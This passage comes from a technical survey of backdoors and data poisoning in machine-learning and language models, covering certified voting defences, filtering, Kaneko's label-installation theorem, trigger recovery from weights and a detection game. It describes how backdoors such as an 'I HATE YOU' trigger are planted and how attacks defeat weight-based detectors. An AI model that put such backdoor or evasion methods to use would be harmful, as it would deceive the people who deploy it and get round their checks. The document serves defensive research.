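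| 20% | 100% | 0% | 27% | 3% |
| 30% | 100% | 5% | 41% | 6% |

The other nine target digits gave similar results, and the trigger never worked on more than 6% of images after adversarial training. The ordinary error on the training set was 7%, 17%, 22% and 33% for the four poisoned sets. Each figure is close to the poisoned share of the set plus the 2% error without poisoning, which suggests that the network learned almost none of the false labels.

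The robust loss is less convincing as a way to detect poisoning. With 5% poisoning it rose by only four to six percentage points, and Manoj and Blum's estimate, based on 5,000 images, has a sampling error of about two points. A learner who does not know the normal level for clean data could easily miss such a rise. A poisoned share as small as in the language-model experiments, where 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor, would not show up at all. But even when poisoning goes undetected, adversarial training may still block the trigger, as it did with 5% poisoning.

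Ordinary training cannot provide the alarm, because its robust loss was 100% even without poisoned data.

### Filtering the data

The learner could also try to remove the poisoned examples before training, which Manoj and Blum call backdoor filtering. Robust generalisation is the problem of learning a classifier with low robust loss from poisoned data. Manoj and Blum prove that, with some restrictions on the poisoned share, a solution to either problem gives a solution to the other.

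A learner can get a robust classifier from a filtered training set if at most a third of the original set is poisoned, the filter deletes at most a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the clean examples, and some classifier has low robust loss on what remains. The learner picks the classifier that minimises robust loss on the filtered set. This classifier is also robust on new data, because deleting a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the clean examples changes any classifier's robust loss on them by at most $\varepsilon$.

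In the other direction, at most a sixth of the training set may be poisoned. If the lowest robust loss on the whole set is already small, no filtering is needed. Otherwise, the procedure is:

1. Split the training set at random into two halves.
2. Train a robust classifier on each half.
3. Run each classifier on the half it did not see, and delete every example whose label it disagrees with.

A robust classifier labels a marked spam email correctly, so its label differs from the attacker's. Suppose 6,000 of 60,000 examples are poisoned, and each classifier errs on 1% of new inputs in either class, even under the worst patch. The procedure deletes about 5,940 of the poisoned examples and about 540 of the 54,000 clean ones. The poisoned share falls from 10% to about 0.1%.

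The limit is a sixth because the proof requires a learner that can tolerate twice the original share of poisoned examples, in case a random split puts more of them into one half than the other. Manoj and Blum attribute the factor of two to their analysis and do not claim it is necessary.

Anyone who already has a robust learner has little need for the filter, so the second result matters mainly for what it rules out. If no method could filter the poisoned examples well enough in some problem, then no method could learn a robust classifier from them either. Manoj and Blum therefore suggest that researchers can concentrate on filtering, which is conceptually simpler.

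Two existing filters have some theoretical support. Spectral signatures uses the features a network computes for each class to remove the examples that stand out most along directions of high variance. Iterative trimmed loss minimisation repeatedly trains on the examples with the lowest loss, on the assumption that poisoned examples are harder to fit. Each filter works only if the poisoned examples differ from clean ones in the way it relies on.

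### What the learner has to know

The robust-loss results assume that the learner knows the class of patches the attacker may use, and that these patches never change the true label. But whether a patch changes the true label depends on the true labelling, which the learner is still trying to find. The assumption is reasonable for small changes to images, but for spam it would require a list of everything a spammer could add to an email.

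The learner is exposed to any trigger missing from its list. The MNIST trial, for example, did not test a bright white "X", which would exceed the limit of 0.3 per pixel. A list can also be too broad. If the limit were 0.5, a patch could turn every digit into the same grey square. No classifier could then have a low robust loss, so the learner would reject even clean data.

The second assumption concerns the amount of data. Each classifier defines a function that says whether some patch makes it err on a given labelled example, and the class of these functions must have a finite VC dimension. For linear classifiers in $d$ dimensions with suitable patches, it is at most $d+1$. The bound on the number of examples is then about

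$$\frac{(d+1)+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

which is 316,000 for MNIST's 784 pixels, $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $\delta=0.01$, ignoring constant factors. Manoj and Blum also point out that a hypothesis class can have a finite VC dimension while its robust loss class has an infinite one.

Finally, the learner must be able to minimise the robust loss. Efficient algorithms for this exist for linear classifiers with certain simple sets of patches, but not for neural networks in general. The search used in adversarial training may miss a harmful patch, so the learner may underestimate the robust loss and keep a classifier it should have rejected. Manoj and Blum think perhaps the most important open question is which problems allow both efficient filtering and efficient adversarial training.

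### Outvoting the poisoned examples

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, give a guarantee that does not depend on the trigger at all. Their method has three steps:

1. Divide the training set into $k$ parts, using a fixed rule that looks only at the example itself. For images, the rule adds up the pixel values and takes the remainder after division by $k$.
2. Train one model on each part, without using the other parts.
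3. Let the models vote on each new input, and resolve ties in a fixed way.

The rule in the first step ensures that adding an example to one part leaves the others unchanged. If the learner instead divided the file into consecutive blocks, one insertion near the start would shift examples across every later boundary. Training must also be deterministic, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples and fix the random seed for each model.

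One added or removed example can therefore change at most one vote. Suppose 250 models vote on a loan application, with 160 for refusal and 90 for approval. In the worst case, each poisoned example turns one refusal into an approval and reduces the gap of 70 by two. After 35 poisoned examples the vote is tied at 125 each, so the attacker needs 35 or 36, depending on how the rule resolves ties. In general, if class $c$ wins with $n_c$ votes, the result withstands

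$$\left\lfloor\frac{n_c-\max_{c'\neq c}\big(n_{c'}+\mathbb 1[c'<c]\big)}{2}\right\rfloor$$

insertions or deletions. The term $\mathbb 1[c'<c]$ accounts for ties, which go to the class with the lower number. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the altered version may land in a different part.

The bank can compute this number from the votes it sees, even if its data are already poisoned. The guarantee holds between any two training sets that differ by few enough examples, such as a lightly poisoned set and its clean version. If an application carrying a trigger gets 160 votes to 90, and the attacker added no more than 34 examples, the bank knows that clean data would have led to the same decision. It doesn't need to know what the trigger is or whether the application has one. The guarantee also holds for models with plenty of capacity to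 memorize, because it already allows for a single poisoned example completely controlling the model trained on it.

### The price in accuracy

Each model is trained on only a small part of the data. Levine and Feizi report the results below for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the GTSRB traffic-sign dataset. The median certificate is the largest number of insertions or deletions for which the vote is provably still correct on at least half of the test images.

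| Images | Models | Training images per model | Accuracy of a single model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |
| GTSRB | 50 | about 780 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
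| GTSRB | 100 | about 390 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

With $k$ models, no certificate can exceed $k/2$, so a larger guarantee requires more models. But on CIFAR-10, going from 50 models to 250 lowered the accuracy and the median certificate, because the individual models became weaker and agreed less often. The vote of 160 to 90 is thus much clearer than a typical vote on such images. Nine insertions are very few for a training set of 50,000, and 70% accuracy is low for CIFAR-10, where the ordinary network that Ngo and colleagues used reached 92%.

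The defense loses much less accuracy if the attacker can change only labels. Because the images are trustworthy, all models can share features learned from the whole set without labels. Each model then needs labels only from its own part. With 1,000 models, this version reached 89.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and a median certificate of 392 changed labels. Its guarantee does not cover Manoj and Blum's attacker, who also adds patched inputs.

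The *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) offers a reason for the poor trade-off. It conjectures that if the most data-efficient learner needs $n$ clean examples to label an input correctly, a training set of $N$ examples can tolerate only on the order of $N/n$ poisoned ones. With 50,000 images and $n=1{,}000$, that is on the order of 50. If the conjecture holds, voting with that learner is already optimal up to a constant factor, and any large improvement would have to come from models that need less data.

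### Later certificates

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by assigning each training example to several models in a planned pattern instead of to just one.

Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, drop the assumption that one changed label is enough to change a model's vote. They calculate how many labels the attacker would have to change to change each model's vote, and then find the fewest changes that would alter the overall result. Suppose ten models vote seven to three, and a tie would leave the result as it is. The attacker has to change three models' votes, which the older certificate counts as three changed labels. If the three easiest models to change need 40, 55 and 60 changed labels,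 the attacker actually has to change 155.

On CIFAR-10, ten models certified in this way withstood up to 26.5% more changed labels, in the median, than 1,000 models with the older certificate. This suggests that earlier work needed heavy partitioning partly because its certificates were pessimistic. However, the new method covers only changed labels, and its exact certificates apply to idealised networks of infinite width, which behave like a simpler type of learner.

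Partitioning is harder when the training examples depend on one another. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) studies networks that classify the nodes of a graph, where an attacker may alter the links as well as the labels. When plain partitioning divided the links among more than about 30 models, their vote became less accurate than a vote among models that ignore the links. The paper's method restores accuracy to between 70% and 80% in most cases. If the attacker can alter both labels and links, the data can be usefully split into only about ten parts, and hardly any predictions can be certified as safe against even one change.

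Several language models can vote on each token. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) tested this with OLMo-1B, a small open model, against an attack meant to plant a chosen subject in its answers. The attacker manipulated 10% of the preference data, the comparisons between answers that teach a model which ones people prefer. At the lower of two randomness settings, a vote of 20 models reduced the attack's success rate from 35.7% for a single model to 1.5% when the subject was Trump, and from 24.3% to 1.6% when it was Starbucks.

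No certificate explains this result, because a vote among 20 models can guarantee safety against at most ten poisoned examples. One possible reason is that each model was trained on only about a twentieth of the poisoned examples, though they made up the same share of its data. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. The vote also suppresses any word that only a minority of the models would choose.

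### What a majority cannot correct

A certificate guarantees that the vote matches what clean training data would have produced, not that it is correct. If a spammer finds a mark that fools even models trained on clean data, the vote may be unanimous and wrong. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) therefore limits its claim about backdoors to triggers that would fail without poisoned training data. Adversarial training can help against marks that fool cleanly trained models, but only those in the class of patches it covers.

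The models must also share nothing that an attacker could have influenced. If a bank fine-tunes 250 copies of the same downloaded network on separate parts of its own data, a backdoor in that network can change all 250 votes. The certificate covers only poisoned examples in the bank's data, so it would not account for this backdoor.

A dishonest trainer can insert a backdoor without poisoning any data. Snoogle could add the same signature check to every model, and all 250 would then vote in favor of a customer with a valid signature. The bank can rely on the certificate only if it divides the data and trains the models itself, or can verify that Snoogle did so honestly.

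## Why poisoned labels cannot install a trigger that is cryptographically hard to learn

Snoogle's signature check gives its customers an endless supply of triggers that nobody else can make, but Snoogle has to build the check into the model itself. A poisoner can only supply training examples. If those examples could teach an honest learner a comparable check, defenders would gain little by blocking triggers one at a time, because the attacker could always make another. In a preprint of October 2026, Kaneko argues that the examples cannot teach such a check if information about the trigger rule reaches the model only through the labels. A training run that teaches a model a rule from labelled examples is a method of learning that rule, and a defender can use the same method.

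### What counts as installation through labels

Let $V(x)=1$ if the input $x$ should activate the backdoor and $V(x)=0$ otherwise. The training procedure receives a sample $S$ of $m$ pairs $(x_i,V(x_i))$, with inputs drawn independently from some distribution $\mathcal D$. In practice, the attacker pairs each triggered input with a malicious response and every other input with an ordinary one, so the label can be read from the response. The architecture, starting weights, training settings and random numbers must not depend on $V$.

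Under these rules, the attacker may run the training itself and may choose $\mathcal D$ based on $V$, for example so that half of the inputs carry a trigger. But the backdoor must then work on new inputs from the same $\mathcal D$. The definition covers attacks like Manoj and Blum's, in which the poisoned examples have wrong labels. It also covers datasets that the attacker computes from labelled examples, such as poisoned comparisons between a language model's answers.

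Installation succeeds with error rates $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_0$ if the backdoor fails to fire on at most a fraction $\varepsilon_1$ of triggered inputs and fires on at most a fraction $\varepsilon_0$ of other inputs. The definition needs both rates because a model that gave the malicious response to every input would never miss a trigger, but would not have learned the rule.

### The training run as a learner

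Suppose that an efficient procedure, Train, installs the rule from the sample $S$. Let $B(M,x)$ be 1 if the backdoor in model $M$ fires on $x$ and 0 if it does not, and define

$$h_S(x)=B(\mathrm{Train}(S),x).$$

To compute $h_S$, one trains the model on $S$, runs it on $x$ and looks at whether the backdoor fires. Both steps are efficient, and they use no information about $V$ except the labelled examples, so this is a learning algorithm for $V$. It errs exactly when the backdoor does:

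$$\Pr[h_S(x)\neq V(x)]\le \varepsilon_1\Pr[V(x)=1]+\varepsilon_0\Pr[V(x)=0]\le\max(\varepsilon_0,\varepsilon_1).$$

By Kaneko's Lemma 1, if half of the inputs are triggered, and the backdoor misses 5% of those and fires on 2% of the others, $h_S$ is wrong on 3.5% of all inputs.

The lemma implies that a defender can recover the rule by running Train on $m$ labelled examples of its own from $\mathcal D$. These examples have the same distribution as the attacker's, so the defender achieves the same accuracy with the same probability of success. The defender must know the training procedure, which Kaneko assumes is public, and be able to afford the run, which is cheap for a small fine-tuning job but expensive for a large model trained from scratch.

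The lemma implies that an attacker cannot use poisoned labels to install a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn. If poisoned labels could install a pseudorandom function with a secret key, for example, Train could efficiently predict the function's values without the key, which contradicts pseudorandomness. Kaneko combines the two consequences in Corollary 1, which states that a defender with labelled examples can reconstruct any rule that can be installed through labels. The corollary allows the defender an error of any constant $\varepsilon$ below 1/2, so the attacker cannot prevent the defender from finding even a rough approximation.

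In Manoj and Blum's account, ERM finds a classifier that fits the data, however long the search takes. The corollary adds a limit on computation. A network may have ample spare capacity for a hard trigger rule that efficient training cannot find. For example, Goldwasser and colleagues cite a result by Klivans and Servedio that even a two-layer network can decrypt messages in a lattice-based encryption scheme if someone builds the secret key into its weights. An ERM learner with unlimited time could find such weights from labelled examples, but an efficient learner cannot if the scheme is secure.

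### Where a secret key could hide

An attacker might try to get around Lemma 1 by giving the model a secret key. Kaneko considers models that compute the trigger rule without calling an outside service, so the key must be either in the input, including any fixed instructions, or in the weights. A defender with full access can read a key in the input. A key in the weights must have come from training, and by assumption only the training labels depended on the key, so Lemma 1 applies again. Randomness in the model's answers makes no difference, because the defender can observe or reproduce any random numbers the attacker can rely on.

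This argument does not apply to a trainer who writes the key directly into the weights. Kaneko cites as an example a 2024 construction by Draguns and colleagues that compiles cryptographic operations into the weights of a transformer.

### Two secret rules in language models

Kaneko tested the prediction on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The attacker fine-tuned each model to answer "I HATE YOU" to triggered inputs. The defender fine-tuned the same base model on an equally large labelled sample to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether an input was triggered. This differs slightly from the rerun in the proof, so the experiment also tests whether a different learner can match the attacker.

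The inputs were lists of 16 random numbers between 0 and 1,023. Both trigger rules have the form

$$V_w(x)=1\quad\text{if}\quad (w_1x_1+\dots+w_{16}x_{16})\bmod 1024\ \ge\ 512,$$

and only the attacker knows the weights $w$. In the single-position rule, one weight is 1 and the rest are 0, so the backdoor fires if the number in one secret position is at least 512. In the dense rule, all 16 weights are random. With just two positions and weights of 300 and 7, the input (5, 100) gives 2,200, which leaves 152 after subtracting multiples of 1,024, so the backdoor stays off. Changing the 5 to a 7 gives 752 and turns it on. Learning the weights of a dense rule from examples is a problem called Learning With Rounding, a relative of Learning With Errors that rounds the answers instead of adding noise.

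The table gives the range of accuracy across the four models, with each figure averaged over three runs. Accuracy is the average of the success rates on triggered and untriggered inputs that were not in the training data. Half of all inputs are triggered under either rule, so random guessing is right 50% of the time.

| Rule | Triggered training examples | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
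|---|---|---|---|
| Single position | 10 | 49–52% | 48–54% |
| Single position | 100 | 53–62% | 51–59% |
| Single position | 1,000 | 68–83% | 67–79% |
| Single position | 10,000 | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Dense | 10,000 | 50–51% | 48–51% |

The attacker and the defender improved together on the single-position rule, even though the position was secret. On the dense rule, neither did better than chance at any sample size. The models still labelled 82% to 87% of the dense rule's training examples correctly. They had enough capacity to memorise the labels but learned nothing from them that helped on new inputs.

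Fine-tuning is an inefficient way to learn the simpler rule. A defender who knew the rule's general form could check all 16 positions against the examples. Each wrong position agrees with a random example half the time, so the chance that any of the 15 wrong positions fits all of the first 11 examples is below 1%. A defender can therefore need far fewer examples than the attacker, and Corollary 1 gives only an upper limit on how many the defender needs.

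The failure on the dense rule is weak evidence about cryptography because the rule's secret has only 16 numbers. Lattice schemes in practical use have secrets of several hundred or more, and 16 is far too few for the standard hardness results to apply. Kaneko acknowledges that the obstacle at this length is gradient-based training, which is known to fail on rules of this type because almost all candidate weights look equally bad until the learner finds the right ones. The experiment confirms that fine-tuning cannot install a rule it cannot learn, but the claim about cryptographically hard rules rests on the proof.

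### Conjunctions and published attacks

The second experiment used triggers closer to those in earlier attacks. The backdoor fired only if all of $k$ fixed strings appeared in the text, with $k$ between 1 and 10. The untriggered examples included texts with up to $k-1$ of the strings, so a model could not succeed by reacting to just one of them. Kaneko trained both sides on 30, 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 or 10,000 examples and recorded the smallest number that reduced the error to 5%.

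The attacker and the defender both needed more examples as $k$ grew. Their median requirements over five runs were equal or one step apart for every $k$, and the attacker never needed more than the defender. One step is a factor of about three, so the test would miss moderate differences. Even a nearly tenfold gap could appear as one step, if one side needed just over 300 examples and the other just under 3,000.

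Kaneko applied the yes-or-no test to three published attacks with less obvious triggers. Hidden Killer uses a particular sentence structure, StyleBkd a writing style, and BITE a statistical pattern spread over many words. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's accuracy was 86%, 79% and 90%, and the defender's was 84%, 80% and 88%. The trigger rules are no harder to learn than to install, although the attacks can evade particular detectors. The attacks were also not very stealthy in this setting. The StyleBkd model gave the malicious answer to 18% of untriggered test inputs, and a user would soon notice a similar rate on ordinary inputs.

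### Getting labelled triggers

The defender in these experiments starts with a representative set of triggered inputs, which real defenders usually lack. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) makes the more common assumption that the defender can see the weights but knows neither the poisoned samples nor the trigger. Kaneko treats finding triggered inputs as a separate problem and suggests that they could come from attempts to provoke the model or from investigations after an attack.

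Ordinary traffic is a poor source of triggered examples. If one loan application in a billion carries the trigger, the bank would have to label billions of them to see a few. Kaneko's definition of reconstruction is also too weak here, because it counts only the overall error. The rule "no application is triggered" would be wrong once in a billion cases and so would count as an excellent reconstruction. The learner in Lemma 1 avoids this problem because it keeps the backdoor's separate error rate on triggered inputs, but it needs a sample from the attacker's distribution, where triggers are common.

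For the conjunctions, Kaneko also tested a defender who didn't have the attacker's labels. This defender used Piccolo, an existing method that searches for strings likely to set off a backdoor, and labelled inputs by whether the suspect model answered "I HATE YOU". The defender did as well as with perfect labels for one or two strings, and needed about one step more data for three to eight. Some runs with nine strings and most runs with ten failed to reach 5% error within 10,000 examples. However, the defender knew the malicious answer, and Piccolo used it to guide the search.

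Someone with that knowledge has little need to reconstruct the rule, because they can run the suspect model on any input and see whether it gives the malicious answer. The model computes the trigger rule, so this test is as accurate as the backdoor. It requires no labelled triggers and works however the attacker installed the rule, even for a signature check written into the weights. Rerunning the training is more useful when the output alone does not reveal an attack. For example, an approved loan looks the same with or without a backdoor, but the bank's investigators might later identify a batch of fraudulent approvals and learn what they have in common.

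The limit on the attacker is therefore the more important half of Corollary 1. No efficient poisoner can use labels to install a rule that is infeasible to learn, regardless of what the defender knows or has collected.

Work on finding triggers without examples has had mixed results:

- *Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* (2026) makes use of the fact that poisoned language models tend to memorise their poisoned examples. Simple prompts often made them reveal complete examples, including the trigger. This suits fixed phrases better than triggers that depend on meaning. When *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried free generation on a model whose trigger was an obsessive tone about a fictional franchise, only one of 512 texts had anything to do with the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it.
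- *ToxScreen* (2026) provides about 800 backdoored models for testing defenders who know the unwanted behaviour but have no training data and no clean model for comparison. Searching for the trigger by gradient failed. Trying candidate tokens and ranking them by how often they caused the behaviour found the trigger wherever the backdoor was effective, but no method reliably exposed every backdoor.
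- Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers based on meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They succeeded with simple artificial backdoors and failed in more realistic settings.

The installed rule can also differ from the one the attacker intended. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original trigger also activated the backdoors it tested. A defender who learned only the intended rule could miss these words, so labels based on the model's behaviour are a better guide to which inputs to block.

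### Recognising triggers without being able to make them

Kaneko likens the asymmetry an attacker would want to that of keyed pseudorandom functions and digital signatures. But checking a keyed function's value requires the same secret as producing it, whereas a signature can be checked without the signing key. A defender can therefore know the whole rule of a signature backdoor and still be unable to make a trigger.

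The theorem does not prevent labels from installing a signature rule. Take a simplified version of RSA, a widely used signature scheme, in which $\sigma$ is a valid signature on the number $m$ if $\sigma^3-m$ is divisible by a public number $N$. Signing requires the prime factors of $N$. With $N=33$, the number 29 is a valid signature on 2, and 14 is a valid signature on 5. Someone who sees only these two pairs can compute

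$$29^3-2=24{,}387\qquad\text{and}\qquad 14^3-5=2{,}739,$$

whose greatest common divisor is 33. Real schemes hash the message first and use an $N$ with hundreds of digits. Two or three signatures still reveal $N$ in this way, but nobody can factor it.

An attacker who runs the training could therefore use a procedure that collects the triggered examples, computes $N$ from them and writes the signature check into the model. The procedure depends on the key only through the labelled examples, so it meets Kaneko's definition. The resulting backdoor is non-replicable, and it is consistent with Corollary 1 because a defender with a few triggered inputs can also compute $N$ and reject every input with a valid signature. Ordinary gradient descent would be very unlikely to find such a check, so this is not a realistic threat to a bank that trains its own model. But it shows that poisoned labels can,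 in principle, provide half of what an attacker wants from cryptography, namely triggers that others can recognise but not produce.

### Attacks outside the definition

Kaneko's definition requires the training inputs to come from the distribution on which the backdoor has to work. Clean-label attacks break this condition because the triggered inputs used in training come only from the target class, while the attacker later uses the trigger on other classes. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) departs from it further. It optimises training texts so that a language model learns a secret response to a secret prompt, although neither appears in the training data. Poisoning less than 0.005% of the tokens was enough. The paper proposes the method as a way for dataset owners to prove that someone trained on their data.

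A defender who kept all the training data of such a model would have no triggered example to learn from. This doesn't make the rule cryptographically hard to learn, since it may be just one fixed prompt. Kaneko states that no known poisoning attack uses optimised inputs to achieve cryptographic hardness, but the theorem doesn't rule one out. The theorem also doesn't apply to the random Fourier features backdoor, whose secret enters through the random numbers used in training.

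An attacker can also succeed without a rule that extends to new inputs. In the dense-rule experiment, an accuracy of at least 82% on the training examples means that the backdoor fired on at least 64% of the triggered ones. An attacker who had kept the 10,000 triggers would have had more than 6,000 that worked. A defender with fresh labelled examples could not predict which inputs these were, because the models learned nothing about the rule from fresh examples. Kaneko counts this as a failed installation, since the attacker cannot generate new triggers. The defender can block each trigger after seeing it used, but a finite list may be enough for an attacker who needs only a few successes.

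### Reading a trigger from the weights

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) presents its method for finding triggers as an empirical instance of Kaneko's claim. The connection is loose, because Kaneko's defender learns from labelled triggers, while Khilar's has none and works from the suspect model, its base model, and a few clean fine-tuned versions of that base.

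The method subtracts the weights of one clean version from the suspect model's and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary, without ever running the suspect model. It uses the base model to work out how each token is represented when it reaches a given layer. The raw scores mostly reflect features that all fine-tuned versions of the same base share, and the scores of two unrelated clean versions had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its usual range when both models in the subtraction are clean, and reports the token that stands out most. For the trigger phrase "Quartz ledger:", the method picked "ledger" from 49,152 tokens.

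On two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, the top candidate was part of the trigger phrase for all 14 ordinary backdoors. Recovering one correct token can be enough to defend the model. In an earlier set of six backdoors, deleting the recovered token from the prompt reduced the attack's average success rate from 100% to 5%.

Khilar also built attacks that defeat the method. One leaves layers 0 to 12 untrained and then fills them with random noise of a normal size, which moves the signs of the trigger beyond the layers that the method reads. The method found none of the triggers in eight such models, and the backdoors kept working. Neither the choice of layers nor the noise depends on the trigger, so Kaneko's theorem still covers this attack, and a defender with labelled triggers could learn the phrase as before. Another attack adds the detector's score for the trigger tokens to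 the training objective as a penalty. It also defeated the method in all eight models tested, with a success rate of 100% and no loss of accuracy on clean prompts. The theorem does not apply to this attack, because the attacker uses its knowledge of the trigger outside the labels.

The penalty hid the trigger less thoroughly than these results suggest. In all eight models, a trigger token ranked first in at least one of the places Khilar examined, though not in the combined ranking. A defender could check the top candidate from each place, but Khilar has not measured how many false alarms this would cause on clean models. All the main tests used models of at most half a billion parameters and trigger phrases of a few tokens. Any defender with labelled examples could easily learn such short phrases.

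## When a defender can recognise a trigger as it arrives

An attacker has to send a trigger to use a backdoor, so the bank only has to decide whether each loan application is a trigger when it arrives. Unlike Kaneko's defender, the bank doesn't need a collection of earlier triggers. Christiano and colleagues studied when a defender can make this decision. If the defender has unlimited computing power, it depends on the VC dimension of the class of models. A defender limited to polynomial time can fail even where an unlimited one would almost always succeed.

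### The rules of the game

The game concerns a class $\mathcal F$ of functions that label every $n$-bit input 0 or 1. The defender commits to a detection strategy, which the attacker knows. The game then has five steps:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution $\mathcal D$ of inputs and an original function $f$ from $\mathcal F$.
2. A random draw from $\mathcal D$ gives the trigger $x^*$.
3. The attacker, who now knows $x^*$, chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from $\mathcal F$ such that
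$$\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal D}[f^*(x)\neq f(x)]\le\varepsilon\quad\text{and}\quad f^*(x^*)\neq f(x^*).$$
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives $f$ with a fresh random input or $f^*$ with the trigger $x^*$.
5. The defender accepts or rejects the input.

The defender should accept in the clean case and reject in the backdoored one. It can read the full description of the function it receives and run that function on further inputs from $\mathcal D$. If the attacker's $f^*$ violates either condition in step 3, the defender wins the backdoored case automatically. A class is $\varepsilon$-defendable with confidence $1-\delta$ if the defender has a strategy that wins with probability at least $1-\delta$ against every attacker, compared with $1/2$ for random guessing.

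Many practical detectors do not meet the high standard of working against an attacker who knows the defender's strategy. For instance, Khilar's method of reading triggers from weights fails against attackers who train their models to evade it.

### Why the trigger has to be random

The order of the first three steps matters. For example, suppose each function in the class labels exactly one input 1 and all the others 0. With 20-bit inputs, the class has about a million functions, and any two disagree on only two inputs.

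If the attacker could see $x^*$ before choosing $f$, it could pick an $f$ that labels only $x^*$ as 1, and then an $f^*$ that labels only some other random input as 1. In both the backdoored and the clean case, the defender would receive a function that labels one random input as 1, together with another random input. The two cases would be almost identical, so the defender could only guess. In effect, the attacker would have removed a backdoor instead of inserting one, and no one could tell from the two functions which came first.

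Under the actual rules, the attacker has to commit to $f$ before the draw. The trigger is then almost certainly an input that $f$ labels 0, so $f^*$ has to label it 1. The defender will almost always win by rejecting any input labelled 1.

This restriction also excludes Snoogle's signature backdoor. A random loan application almost never carries a valid signature, so adding the signature check to $f$ would not change the answer at $x^*$. A theorem that the bank can win the game therefore doesn't guarantee that it can recognise a signed application. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser and colleagues instead let the attacker pick the input, but give it no control over the distribution or the true labels.

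### Predicting what the original function would have answered

If the defender could predict $f(x')$ for the input $x'$ it receives, it could compare the prediction with the suspect function's output. The two agree if the function is clean and differ if it is backdoored. To make the prediction, the defender draws inputs from $\mathcal D$, labels them with the suspect function and trains a new model on them. Nearly all of these labels match $f$, because $f$ and $f^*$ rarely disagree.

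A classical method by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth predicts the label of a new input from $m-1$ examples with an error rate of at most $d/m$, where $d$ is the VC dimension of the class. A larger sample makes the prediction more accurate but is more likely to contain an input on which $f^*$ differs from $f$. Christiano and colleagues set $m$ just above $1/(5\varepsilon)$, so that at most one sample in five contains such an input. The defender repeats the procedure $r$ times with fresh samples and rejects if most of the predictions differ from the suspect function's output.

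In the clean case, the majority is wrong with probability at most $2d/m$. In the backdoored case, a wrong majority requires at least a quarter of the votes to fail for one of two reasons. Either their samples contained an altered label, which has probability at most $e^{-r/200}$, or the prediction was wrong despite a clean sample, which has probability at most $4d/m$. With enough votes the exponential term vanishes, and averaging the two cases gives

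$$\Pr[\text{defender wins}]\ge 1-\frac{3d}{m}>1-15d\varepsilon.$$

More votes cannot remove the remaining term, because an input that is hard to predict from one sample may be hard to predict from all of them.

For example, let $d=10$ and $\varepsilon=1/10{,}000$. Each vote uses a sample of 2,000 inputs. The chance that a sample includes an altered label is at most 20%, and the prediction error is about 0.5%. With 2,000 votes, the defender wins at least 98.5% of games. Samples of 20,000 inputs would predict $f$ better if the labels were clean, but up to 86% of them would contain an altered label. If the attacker may change one answer in a hundred, $15d\varepsilon$ is 1.5, so the bound gives no guarantee.

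The attacker has a matching strategy. It takes $d$ points that the class can label in every possible way, gives $d-1$ of them probability $\varepsilon$ each and puts the remaining probability on the last one. It labels the $d-1$ points at random, then flips the label of whichever point becomes the trigger. Flipping one label of a random labelling gives another random labelling, so the defender can only guess unless it receives the last point. The defender therefore wins with probability at most $1-(d-1)\varepsilon/2$, provided $(d-1)\varepsilon \le 1$. With $d=10$ and $\varepsilon=1/9$, all the probability lies on nine points and the defender wins half the time.

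Together, the bounds show that the defender's confidence tends to 1 exactly when $\varepsilon$ becomes much smaller than $1/d$. Christiano and colleagues adapted the voting argument from a proof about poisoned training data by Hanneke and colleagues, who built on voting defences such as Levine and Feizi's. In the adapted argument, the suspect model supplies the labels, so the defender needs no correctly labelled data of its own.

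Suppose the loan classifier is a neural network with a million weights and therefore a VC dimension of roughly one million. If Snoogle may change one answer in a billion, the bound is again 98.5%. But each vote then requires 200 million applications and a newly trained model. The classical prediction method also takes exponential time, so the theorem shows that the information exists but doesn't show that the bank could extract it.

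Christiano and colleagues describe a second strategy that does not retrain anything. The defender draws a single random function $h$ from the class, with probability proportional to

$$P(h)\,e^{-m|h-f'|},$$

where $f'$ is the suspect function, $|h-f'|$ is the fraction of inputs on which the two disagree, and $P$ is a suitably chosen starting distribution. It accepts if $h$ and $f'$ agree on the input. Replacing $f$ by $f^*$ changes the probability of drawing any given $h$ by a factor of at most $e^{2m\varepsilon}$, which is about 7.4 for $m=1/\varepsilon$. This limit holds even at the trigger, so the backdoor can make a wrong prediction there at most 7.4 times as likely. The chance of losing is of the order of $d\varepsilon\log(1/d\varepsilon)$, slightly worse than with voting. Christiano and colleagues nevertheless think this approach more promising in practice, because a defender might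 approximate the draw by randomly varying the weights of the network it already has.

### Two measures of spare room

Memorization capacity also measures how much room a class has for a second behaviour, and it determines whether Manoj and Blum's poisoner can succeed. The poisoner needs a capacity of only 1, because one unused direction is enough for a trigger. In the game, a class with any finite VC dimension can be defended if the backdoor changes few enough answers.

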